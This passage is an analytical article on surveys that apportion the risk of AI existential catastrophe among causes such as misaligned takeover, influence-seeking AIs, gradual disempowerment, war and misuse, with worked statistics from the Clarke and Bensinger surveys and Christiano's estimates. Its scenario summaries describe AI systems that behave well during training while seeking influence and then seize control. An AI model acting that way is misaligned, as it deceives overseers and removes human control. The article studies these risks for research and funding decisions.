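# How surveys divide the probability of an AI catastrophe among its possible causes

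## The possible causes of an AI catastrophe and what it means to divide its probability

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects or control. Some researchers in computer science, philosophy and public policy think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one, and since the early 2010s they have surveyed experts on how likely that is. Most of these surveys ask for one number. A few also ask about possible causes, such as AI systems seizing control, people using AI to kill or rule others, a war, or humanity gradually becoming irrelevant. Funders and governments can use the answers to decide whether to spend their next million dollars on making AI systems reliable, on laws and treaties, or on guarding against terrorists. But the question "what share of the risk comes from this cause?" can mean at least three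 different things, and the same person can honestly give a different number for each.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI dangers, call a disaster catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was catastrophic in this sense. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery, but it need not kill anyone. A dictatorship that no one could ever remove would count. Researchers disagree about whether an existential catastrophe must also be sudden. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, but argues that smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. A survey respondent who agrees with Ord may give slow decline almost no share of the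 probability, however likely they think it is.

### The families of scenario

The oldest scenario on the usual lists is a fast takeover by one system. Its best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises the argument that a single AI project might get so far ahead of the rest that it could achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were. This is alarming because of two further claims, that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal and that almost any final goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

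In *What failure looks like*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) thought that failure would probably look different. In the first part of his account, society hands more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue whatever people can easily measure. Police systems, for instance, reduce reported crime by hiding information and suppressing complaints, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over society's direction. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well in training because that helps them gain influence, and they would behave well until the world could no longer recover if they all failed at once. This second part is a misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control from humans, as in Bostrom's story but with many systems instead of one. The first part borders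 on gradual loss of control, in which humans lose influence step by step without any single seizure of power. Christiano admits that there is no clear boundary between the two parts.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest account of gradual loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If cheaper and better machines replace these people, that need disappears. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to give its citizens a say. This can happen without any AI system plotting it. Kasirzadeh's version differs in that a long run of lesser harms weakens society until an outside shock triggers a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mixes the two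 versions. It defines gradual loss of control by its triggering event, then illustrates it with workers who lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. A survey respondent could understand the phrase in either sense.

In the remaining families, the decisive actors are human. AI-enabled human takeover means that a person or small group uses AI to seize or entrench power, for example in a permanent dictatorship. The AI may do exactly what they tell it to. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, an early research agenda for that field, lists lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors as tools that could shift power from the public to its leaders. Dafoe lists war separately. Advanced AI could make a first strike look winnable or upset the balance between great powers, and either might tempt a state to attack early. It could also make a crisis move too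 fast for human leaders to manage.

Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do great harm, is the most loosely defined category. Its standard examples are bioweapons and cyberattacks, but Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts every existential risk that stems from human decisions about AI, including war and totalitarianism. Grey and Segerie limit misuse to intentional harm and class the concentration of power as a "systemic" risk, along with mass unemployment. The talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* adds a separate category for accidents, in which an AI with power over something important unintentionally gets it wrong. Two surveys that each report a figure for misuse can therefore be measuring different things.

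### Causes and remedies

Three kinds of work aim to lower these risks. Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Governance work deals with the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Misuse work tries to stop people causing mass harm with AI, and includes safeguards, biosecurity and cyber defence.

Many remedies aimed at one cause of an AI catastrophe also reduce the risk from others. Alignment research is the obvious remedy for takeover, treaties for war, and biosecurity for plague, and Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears responsibility partly because they expect this to show where intervention would work. Sometimes it does. But Dafoe thinks the danger from misaligned AI is much greater when labs and countries race each other, since safety measures take time and money. An agreement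 that slowed the race would therefore reduce a risk whose immediate cause is a technical failure. Dafoe also makes the stronger claim that the right institutions are close to necessary and sufficient for handling all the main risks on the list. Anyone who thinks alignment is very hard will resist this claim, because researchers would still have to solve the technical problem in the extra time an agreement gave them.

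Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the pairing either, because AI systems are central to it, yet Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each one with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Grey and Segerie place racing between developers in none of their three causal categories, and instead class it as an "amplifier" that makes every risk worse. A survey built on those categories would have no line for racing, although racing is a large part of what governance work tries to reduce.

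### Three ways to divide 20%

Maria, an invented researcher, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%. The table below lists the five stories that make up her beliefs about how it could happen, with the probability of each in percentage points. The last three columns show how many points she thinks a very large effort of each kind would remove.

| Maria's story | Probability | Alignment effort removes | Governance effort removes | Misuse effort removes |
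|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI seizes control in peacetime | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| A war drives states to hand their weapons to AI, which then seizes control | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Humans lose influence step by step | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A war fought with AI-designed weapons kills everyone | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A small group releases an AI-designed pathogen | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

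One way to question Maria is to ask for a conditional split. She supposes that the catastrophe has happened and gives each cause a share: 50% to misaligned AI takeover, 20% to gradual loss of control, 15% to war and 15% to misuse. To turn a share back into a probability, multiply it by the total:

P(catastrophe from a cause) = P(catastrophe) × P(that cause, given catastrophe)

If a survey respondent puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and attributes half of it to takeover, then takeover accounts for 10 percentage points. We can't infer the total from the shares alone, because a colleague who puts it at 2% could give the same shares, with takeover at 1 percentage point.

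The shares should sum to 100%, which requires the options to form a partition, a list of possibilities that do not overlap and together leave nothing out. Maria's options overlap in her second story, which involves both a war and a takeover. She counted it as a takeover because an AI ended up in charge. If she had classified it by what started the trouble, war would have received 35% and takeover 30%, reversing their ranking without any change in her beliefs.

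Mixed stories like this one are common in the literature. Christiano expects the final collapse to come during a period of weakness, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI with a great deal of force, which a misaligned system could use for its own ends. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues show society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. If people do fight back, a slow decline could end in violent conflict, and a survey respondent would have to choose which cause to count it under.

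A survey designer can use rules to assign each outcome to exactly one category. Martin does this with a chain of questions. Leaving AI takeover aside, the first is whether humans go extinct. If they do, Martin asks whether weapons killed them and whether there was a war. If they survive, Martin asks whether a stable social order holds them back permanently and whether it is plainly dystopian. Some of the resulting groupings are odd, such as putting extinction by a terrorist's engineered plague under "decay" with the failure of automated infrastructure. The chain also has a gap, since a ruined civilisation whose survivors never rebuild is neither extinct nor living under a stable order. Grey and Segerie consider that outcome extremely improbable, so the gap may be small.

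A designer can also drop the partition and ask for a separate probability for each cause, such as the probability of an existential catastrophe in which war plays an essential part. The second story now counts under two headings, and Maria answers 10% for takeover, 7% for war, 4% for gradual loss of control and 3% for misuse. These sum to 24%, which is 4 points more than her total because the causes overlap. Someone who saw only her four answers could not work out that total. It could be anywhere from 10%, if the other causes occurred only alongside a takeover, to 24%, if no two causes ever occurred together.

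People who ask for separate probabilities may also forget to ask whether each event would be existential. Martin scores scenarios on both plausibility and severity, and admits that the scores are intuitive. Decay is rated highly plausible with moderate to low severity, and war moderately plausible with high severity. Martin calls war the biggest threat, but scoring plausibility alone would have put decay first.

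The third approach is a counterfactual question: how much of the 20% would vanish if one thing were different? Maria thinks a huge technical alignment effort would remove 8 points. Seven come from the two takeover stories, and one comes from gradual loss of control, because reliable AI advisers might help people notice what was happening to them. Three points of takeover risk would remain, since some developers would ignore the research or apply it badly. So takeover makes up half of her total risk, while alignment research would remove two fifths of the total, including some risk that doesn't come from takeover. Governance would remove 12 points, more than any other effort, although bad governance is not on her list of causes.

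Her three counterfactual answers sum to 22 points, which is more than the total risk. In the second story, either preventing the war or making the AI reliable would usually avert the catastrophe, so both answers count the same reduction in risk. Carrying out both efforts would reduce the risk by less than the sum of the two answers. The answers also depend on how large an effort she imagines and what she compares it with, so a survey has to specify, for example, whether the effort is doubling today's research budget or mobilising a whole civilisation.

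### Why researchers began to ask around 2020

Early surveys asked for the total probability of an AI catastrophe. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012–2014. In it, people in philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. Few people had reason to ask for a breakdown by cause while most discussion of AI risk centered on one kind of story.

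Critics challenged that story soon after Bostrom's book appeared. Brundage's review collects three early objections. Economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world. Researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more effort reliably speeds up a technology, which Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion seemed to need. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has since warned of its dangers, suggested in 2015 that machines might hit a wall of complexity. In a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capabilities could give one project control of the world, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

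None of these objections showed that AI was safe, and over the next few years researchers described other routes to disaster. Dafoe listed several in 2018, and Christiano described two in 2019. One of the first readers to reply to Christiano doubted that any single story, however broad, could cover most of the probability, and listed five more. By August 2020 there were enough rival scenarios for a team surveying safety and governance researchers to ask how they would divide the probability among them, assuming a catastrophe had occurred. In May 2021 a similar group received a two-question survey with a counterfactual question about how likely the future was to be drastically worse for lack of technical safety research.

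## Safety researchers asked which scenario would have happened

Maria began her conditional split by supposing that the catastrophe had already happened. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose the same, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the one that occurred. They ran the survey in August 2020, and 75 people (56%) replied. They had invited independent researchers and staff at a dozen or more organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the funder Open Philanthropy. They published a summary in June 2021 but withheld the full paper, though a few other writers saw it and reported more of its numbers.

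These respondents had made AI risk their career, so their answers can't represent those of AI researchers in general. The answers are also dated, since they were given more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The survey is still useful because the people who ran it have described its faults unusually frankly, and anyone who asks for a conditional split will face some of the same ones.

### The scenarios and their exclusion clauses

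Respondents gave probabilities to five named scenarios and to a catch-all option. Two of the five came from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* and appear in the table under short names.

| Option | What happens | What the option leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system, hostile to humanity, quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future holds very little that people value | Nothing stated |
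| Influence-seeking AIs (Christiano's part 2) | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence for good | Nothing stated |
| Measurable goals (Christiano's part 1) | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Cases where "Superintelligence" or influence-seeking AIs also occur |
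| War | Humans fight a war that AI has made worse, and their own deliberate acts are the immediate cause of the catastrophe | Catastrophes that would have happened without developments in AI |
| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by misusing AI on purpose | Misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI |
| Other scenarios | Anything else | |

The team asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

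The exclusion clauses settle how to classify some of the mixed stories. Maria's war in which states hand their weapons to AI, and the AI then seizes control, would not count as war here because the immediate cause is the AI, not a deliberate human act. Other stories still fit two options. Suppose two states go to war over territory, as they would have without AI, and one releases an AI-designed pathogen that kills everyone. This fits the war option because AI turned the war into an existential catastrophe. It also fits misuse, whose exclusion covers only wars that AI brought about. If several influence-seeking systems emerge and one quickly outgrows the rest, a respondent could choose either "Superintelligence" or influence-seeking AIs.

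Several respondents noticed that the scenarios overlapped, and Clarke (2021) agrees with them in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*. Before the launch, the team had struggled to decide whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. It held about ten calls in which a tester filled in a draft while thinking aloud, and one tester's suggestion on this question led to a change that the next tester wanted to undo. Exclusion clauses reduce double counting, but respondents have to remember them all while they estimate.

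### A flat average of strong opinions

As a group, the respondents did not favour any particular scenario. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". An even split over six options would give each 16.7%. People tend towards even splits whatever the options are, so such similar averages are weak evidence that anyone thought the scenarios equally likely.

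Few respondents seem to have thought the scenarios equally likely. Clarke and colleagues report that 96% of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less. A person could do that with a nearly even split, such as 10, 15, 15, 20, 20 and 20, but 89% gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Anyone in this last group whose answers sum to 100% put at least 70% on the other three scenarios. About half of the respondents gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%.

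To judge how divided this group was, the team compared it with an imaginary one. Picture the respondents in six equal camps, each certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of the people answer 100% and everyone else answers 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. Members of the camp that believes in the option are 83.3 points away from that mean, and everyone else is 16.7 points away. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, is therefore:

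(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) = 27.8 points

The deviation would be zero if everyone had given the same answer. The actual deviations ranged from 9 to 18 points, with 13 for "Superintelligence". The respondents were therefore between a third and two thirds of the way from complete agreement to complete polarisation.

The means alone could not have shown this. The mean for every option is 16.7% if people fall into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, but also if everyone is unsure and splits their answer evenly. The difference matters to a funder seeking their advice. Everyone in the evenly split group would approve of a spread of projects, while five sixths of the polarised group would think any given project was aimed at something that won't happen.

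The respondents were not very certain of these strong opinions. When the team asked them to rate their certainty from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds of a fair die), the median rating was 2.

It is hard to say what separated people who favoured different scenarios. When a reader asked whether people who rated one scenario highly also tended to rate another highly, the team found only weak correlations, though it thought the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the full paper, describes a slight difference by profession. People in government and policy work worried more about war and misuse, and people in technical work worried more about failures to get AI systems to optimise for the right thing. The gap was something like 15% against 10%. Because the medians for the five named scenarios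 all lay within 2.5 points of each other, inviting a different mix of people could easily have put a different scenario first.

Averaging the splits also counts every respondent equally, however large or small a risk they see. Suppose one respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% and is sure it would be a takeover, while another puts it at 2% and is sure it would be a war. Averaging their splits gives takeover and war 50% each, but averaging the probabilities they give each scenario yields 20% for takeover and 1% for war, which makes takeover about 95% of the risk. The real respondents' estimates of the total risk varied even more, from 0.1% to 100% with a median of about 10%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. If respondents with higher estimates also put more of the risk on takeover, averaging the splits understates takeover's share of the risk the group saw.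 Outsiders can't check this because, as Clarke explains, the team had promised that only its three members would see the raw answers.

### Adding up the shares

The six medians sum to between 70% and 82.5%, rather than 100%, because a median is the middle answer and doesn't reflect how far the high answers lie above it. Suppose three people divide 100% among three causes, and each gives 80% to a different cause and 10% to each of the other two. Every cause then has a median of 10%, so the medians sum to 30%, although each person's answers sum to 100%. The survey shows a milder version of this effect, with a minority of high answers pulling each mean well above its median.

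For the same reason, adding up the medians underestimates the weight that respondents gave to misaligned AI. The medians for "Superintelligence", influence-seeking AIs and measurable goals sum to between 30% and 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's three answers and took the median of those totals, they got 50%. People who agree that misaligned AI accounts for half the probability can still disagree about which version of it is most likely, and then every version gets a low median. The 50% is the better figure for a funder choosing between alignment research and everything else, though three of the six options were about misaligned AI, so an even split would also have given 50%.

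The figures for war and misuse are more puzzling. Martin, citing the full paper, later put them at 26% together, with 49% for the three misaligned-AI scenarios and 25% for "other". Martin presents the figures for the misaligned-AI scenarios as means. But in the published summary, every named scenario has a mean of at least 15%, so the means for war and misuse should add up to at least 30%. The most likely explanation is that the 26% was calculated by subtracting 49% and 25% from 100%.

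That subtraction assumes that the means sum to 100%, but they sum to at least 105%. Martin's individual means for the three misaligned-AI scenarios are 16%, 16% and 18%, war and misuse add at least 30%, and "other" adds 25%. The one-hour rule probably explains the excess. Suppose Ann gives takeover 60% and war 40%, while Ben, who has never thought about war, leaves it blank and gives takeover 100%. The mean for takeover is 80% and the mean for war is 40%, because only Ann answered, so the two means sum to 120%. Counting Ben's blank as zero would lower the mean for war to 20% and the sum to 100%. Respondents who counted an overlapping story under two options could also have added to the excess.

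Both 26% and "a little over 30%" are fair summaries of what these researchers thought about war and misuse, depending on how one treats the people who had no opinion. I would not draw conclusions from the difference, and neither figure is a clean measure. Clarke warns about screening questions in general that people who have thought longest about a scenario are likely to take it more seriously. An hour of thought is a small requirement, but it may still have raised the averages for the less familiar scenarios by excluding people who didn't think those scenarios were worth that much time.

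The 50% for misaligned AI also corrects a common way of reading the survey. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* concludes that even people who work on aligning AI mostly see only about a 10% chance that unaligned AI will drive humanity extinct. But that 10% was for existential catastrophes from AI of every kind, including wars and permanent dictatorships. If about half of it belongs to misaligned AI, the figure for misaligned AI is nearer 5%, and for extinction alone it is lower again. (Multiplying one median by another gives only a rough answer.)

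The same blog post calls it surprising that war and misuse were not rated more likely than the other scenarios. It argues that people could do terrible things with fairly ordinary AI before anyone builds the systems that the more futuristic scenarios need. Such harms may come first, but the question was about existential catastrophes, and humanity might recover from even a terrible war or plague, though not from a permanent takeover.

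Opinion had also shifted before 2020. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may still have believed in a sudden jump in AI capabilities but come to think that another disaster would happen first. A researcher who started in 2014 could also hardly have given weight to scenarios that became prominent only a few years later. The team later regretted naming the option "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book contains many scenarios and the option covered only the one that most readers remember.

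### What "other" held

The option with no description had the highest median. Some respondents wrote down the scenarios they had in mind for it. Most of these had no public write-up at the time, and the rest had received less attention than the five on the list. Martin read the descriptions and found that at least a few were explicitly variations on the three misaligned-AI scenarios. Allowing for this, Martin judged that the listed takeover scenarios and close variants accounted for between 50% and 75% of the probability, and probably nearer 50%.

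Martin also drew on the survey for the later overview of misuse, which describes totalitarian states and decaying civilisations, so some of the answers under "other" presumably involved similar scenarios.

When a share of 20% or 25% has no agreed content, a funder can only pay for more thinking. Clarke and colleagues recommended roughly that, calling for people to work out the existing scenarios in more detail and look for new ones. They admitted that earlier attempts to settle these disagreements had failed, which might mean the problem is hard, but they thought so few people had tried that easy progress remained.

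Some of the "other" share may come from the survey's broad definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which includes any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this could include a nuclear war that ruins the world in 2050, even if nobody has built human-level AI by then. The war would count as a catastrophe due to AI if a safe and powerful AI would have prevented it.

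The team replied that it had meant to include such cases and should have told respondents so. Schuett accepted the criticism, but guessed that most participants had not thought of these cases and that the cases had probably not distorted the results much. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count them. Anyone who did count them would have had only one option to put them under, because the misaligned-AI scenarios and misuse all need an AI that does harm, and the war option requires that developments in AI made the difference.

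Another commenter thought it was a bad mistake to combine harm from too much AI with harm from too little, because one might be a reason to shut AI research down and the other a reason to fund more of it. The team answered that humanity could avoid both by making different decisions about AI, and that it wanted to learn which dangers people expected, not what they would do about them. That is a fair defence given the survey's aim, but it also means that the share for "other" should not be used to decide funding.

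### The authors' own doubts

Clarke thinks the problem wasn't limited to one definition. Most of the questions asked for precise probabilities of things that the survey had described imprecisely. Two respondents could interpret "existential catastrophe" or "misuse" differently and so effectively answer different questions, and the data wouldn't show it. A question could be more precise, for instance by asking about a loss of at least 10% of the value of the future, but Clarke doubts that any set of more precise definitions would have satisfied nearly all of the participants. When the team tried to sort people's reasons for working on AI risk into "general" and "specific" arguments, it had to give up on drawing conclusions because some respondents rejected the distinction or didn't understand it.

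Clarke would now ask more open questions. Clarke would also consider interviews, where researchers can ask people what they mean, or something like a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. With a population this small, interviewing a large part of it might have taken less time than perfecting a questionnaire.

The team did not preregister its analysis, meaning it did not commit in advance to how it would examine the data. It searched the results for patterns twice, and was told after the first search that its conclusions were flawed. Its broader claims therefore warrant more caution than the medians and means, which simply describe what 75 people answered.

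In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one reader used the results to estimate where effort would matter most. The reader matched each scenario with a field of work that would make it less likely, and calculated that work on a partial version of the alignment problem would be as important as work on the hard version, and work on cooperation about half as important.

In reply, the team gave three reasons for doubt: the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field of work corresponds to exactly one scenario. The team thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful than comparing whole fields.

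The reader was not convinced, and was right that weak estimates are no reason to ignore a survey unless better ones exist. A rough comparison of whole fields also takes far less work than a careful comparison of plans. The reader then asked a more modest question, whether the survey at least showed that alignment, governance, cooperation and work against misuse are all within a factor of ten of each other in importance. The averages are within that range, given the reader's matching of fields to scenarios, but individual respondents' estimates often are not. Someone who gives one scenario 70% and another 5% considers the first fourteen times as likely. The survey also contains no information about how much of any scenario a given kind of work would prevent.

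### Christiano's own split

Paul Christiano published his own estimates in 2023, which avoid the averaging problem because they come from one person. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets them out. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and the other 9 came from things like a more destructive war or terrorism.

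He gave 46% to his widest category, that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. That is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death without one, and 15 for everything else that might go permanently wrong while technology is changing very fast, such as people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia, or unwise commitments.

Dividing these by 46 gives a conditional split of 48% for takeover, 20% for mass death by other means and 33% for the rest. Christiano's takeover share is close to the survey's 50% for misaligned AI, but this isn't independent confirmation, because much of the survey's list came from him. He gave more weight to miscellaneous ways of ruining the future than to war and terrorism, much as the survey's respondents gave more to "other" than to either war or misuse. One reader observed that, on Christiano's view, most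 of the 46% didn't seem to come "from AI". Under the survey's definition, nearly all of it would count, because different decisions about AI could presumably have avoided it.

Another commenter, whose numbers were otherwise similar to Christiano's, was more skeptical about catastrophes without a takeover, because they thought the world was robust enough that derailing it would take active effort. Much of the disagreement over shares is about how robust the world is. If civilisation usually recovers from wars, plagues and bad governments, then takeover accounts for most of the existential risk, because few other catastrophes would do permanent damage.

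Christiano warned readers not to put much weight on these estimates. He said that they had half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that estimate.

In his replies to readers, Christiano estimated that the probability of takeover by human-built AI would be about 50%, rather than 15%, if nobody made any effort to avoid it. This implies that he expected people's efforts to remove about 35 percentage points of risk. He doubted that the question was fully coherent, because a company that wants a good product will do some of the work anyway, which makes "no effort" hard to define.

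By November 2026 Christiano was much more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto that month, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. He defined takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running things, with a person who wanted to stop them having as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September, but he was speaking in a personal capacity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

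These figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The 22% had no three-year limit and accounted for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. The coin flip assumes development at full speed, so it is closer to his earlier 50% for a world that makes no effort, except that he now expected the danger within three years. All of the new figures are about takeover. He also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, a remark that became the headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. In 2023, his estimate for mass death had included 11 points from takeover and 9 from everything else. The remark suggests that takeover's share had grown, but it only ranks causes of death, so it doesn't give a new split of the 46%.

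He feared takeover, but his main request in the interview with Patel concerned security rather than alignment research. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect their models and methods from theft. Otherwise, a company that saw its systems going wrong and slowed down might lose the race to whoever had stolen its work. He also thought no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

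## Safety researchers asked what would have prevented the loss

In 2020, the researchers who divided the probability of a catastrophe among its possible causes did not say what would have prevented it. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked a similar group how much of the risk came from doing too little technical research. He invited about 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI. They belonged to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, about 38%. Bensinger published all the anonymized answers and comments in a spreadsheet, so anyone can recalculate the results and often see why a person gave a particular number.

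### Two questions and two million years of research

Question 1 asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. Question 2 asked about the same loss, but caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Bensinger had planned to ask only question 1, and added something like question 2 after another researcher, Carl Shulman, suggested it.

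In his notes, Bensinger asked respondents to judge "too little" against a world like ours except for a huge civilisational effort on technical safety. In that world, engineers learn to run human minds on computers, and ten thousand top researchers use this to work together on safety for 200 years, as they experience time, well before anyone builds human-level AI. The new technology is assumed to change nothing else. The effort amounts to two million researcher-years, which would take a field of a thousand people two thousand years. Bensinger ruled out a more extreme comparison, with a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

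Question 1 is therefore a counterfactual question. As long as the extra research never causes a catastrophe of its own, the answer should be:

Answer to question 1 = P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe after the huge research effort)

Maria, the hypothetical researcher who puts the total risk at 20%, thinks a very large alignment effort would reduce it by 8 percentage points, so she would answer 8% to question 1. Question 2 names a cause instead of a remedy, and she would answer 10% if she counts only her two takeover stories as cases of AI systems defying their deployers.

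Question 2 is about misaligned systems, whatever made them misaligned, though people sometimes take it to be about careless deployers who fail to apply the research. If a company's system seizes control, that counts whether the company followed the best available methods or skipped every test, because either way the system did something nobody intended. An obedient AI that keeps a dictator's regime in power forever does not count, however reckless the people who sold it. One MIRI respondent, who answered 98% and 96%, expected many deployers not to care what happened. The respondent still called the result unintended, since even a careless deployer doesn't expect instant death, but would have lowered the second answer to about 85% if such cases were excluded.

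### The answers

One respondent gave ranges, 10–50% for question 1 and 10–90% for question 2, and complained that something "pathological" happened when they tried to answer. The other 43 gave single figures, from about 2% to 98% on both questions. The table shows their medians and means. Respondents could tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis.

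| Respondents | Number | Median, question 1 | Median, question 2 | Mean, question 1 | Mean, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gave single figures | 43 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Ticked only technical research | 26 | 22.5% | 35% | 34% | 42% |
| Ticked only governance or strategy | 10 | 12% | 16.5% | 19% | 32% |
| Named MIRI as their employer | 5 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Named another organisation | 22 | 12.5% | 26% | 19% | 28% |

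Technical researchers gave higher medians than governance researchers on both questions, but ten people are too few to support much of a comparison. The governance group's answers to question 2 were 6, 10, 10, 12, 15, 18, 50, 50, 50 and 95%. If the person who said 15% had said 50%, the median would have risen from 16.5% to 34%, almost the same as the technical group's. The gap between the two questions is larger for technical researchers when measured by medians (12.5 points against 4.5), but larger for governance researchers when measured by means (13 points against 8).

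Of the 43 respondents, 29 gave a lower answer to question 1 than to question 2, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a higher answer to question 1. Bensinger may have encouraged lower answers to question 1. He wrote in his notes that someone might give one if they thought misaligned AI would remain a serious danger even after a huge research effort, but he gave no reason for a higher answer.

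The overall medians are 10 points apart, but the median gap between a respondent's two answers is only 5 points, and 25 of the 43 respondents had a gap of 5 points or less. Twelve respondents with gaps of 20 points or more account for most of the difference between the means. So most respondents thought enough technical research would deal with nearly all of the risk from misaligned AI, while a sizeable minority thought a lot of risk would remain.

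### Why the answers do not add up to a total

The medians can't meaningfully be added to give a 50% risk, or treated as shares in the ratio of two to three, because the same catastrophe can count under both questions. If an AI seizes control because nobody had worked out how to align it, the loss comes from both a misaligned system and too little research. Twelve of the 43 respondents gave answers to the two questions that sum to more than 100%.

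Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they say what percentage of a disease is due to smoking or obesity. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains the usual measure:

Attributable fraction = (P(disease) − P(disease without the exposure)) / P(disease)

The top line has the same form as the answer to question 1, with too little research as the exposure. The fractions for separate causes usually add up to more than the total, as Maria's counterfactual answers do, because one heart attack can count towards both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Levine concludes that dividing up causes that act together is meaningless, and that the fraction is useful for prevention only if someone can name the intervention that would produce the drop. Question 1 includes such an intervention, but nobody could carry it out.

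Subtracting one answer from the other is safer, but it doesn't give the risk that would remain after the research. Maria answered 8% to question 1 and 10% to question 2, a difference of 2 points, yet she thinks 3 points of takeover risk would remain. The difference is smaller because one of her 8 points comes from gradual loss of control, which she did not count under question 2. When the answer to question 1 is the lower one, the difference is the minimum misalignment risk that could remain.

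### Solving the problem and applying the solution

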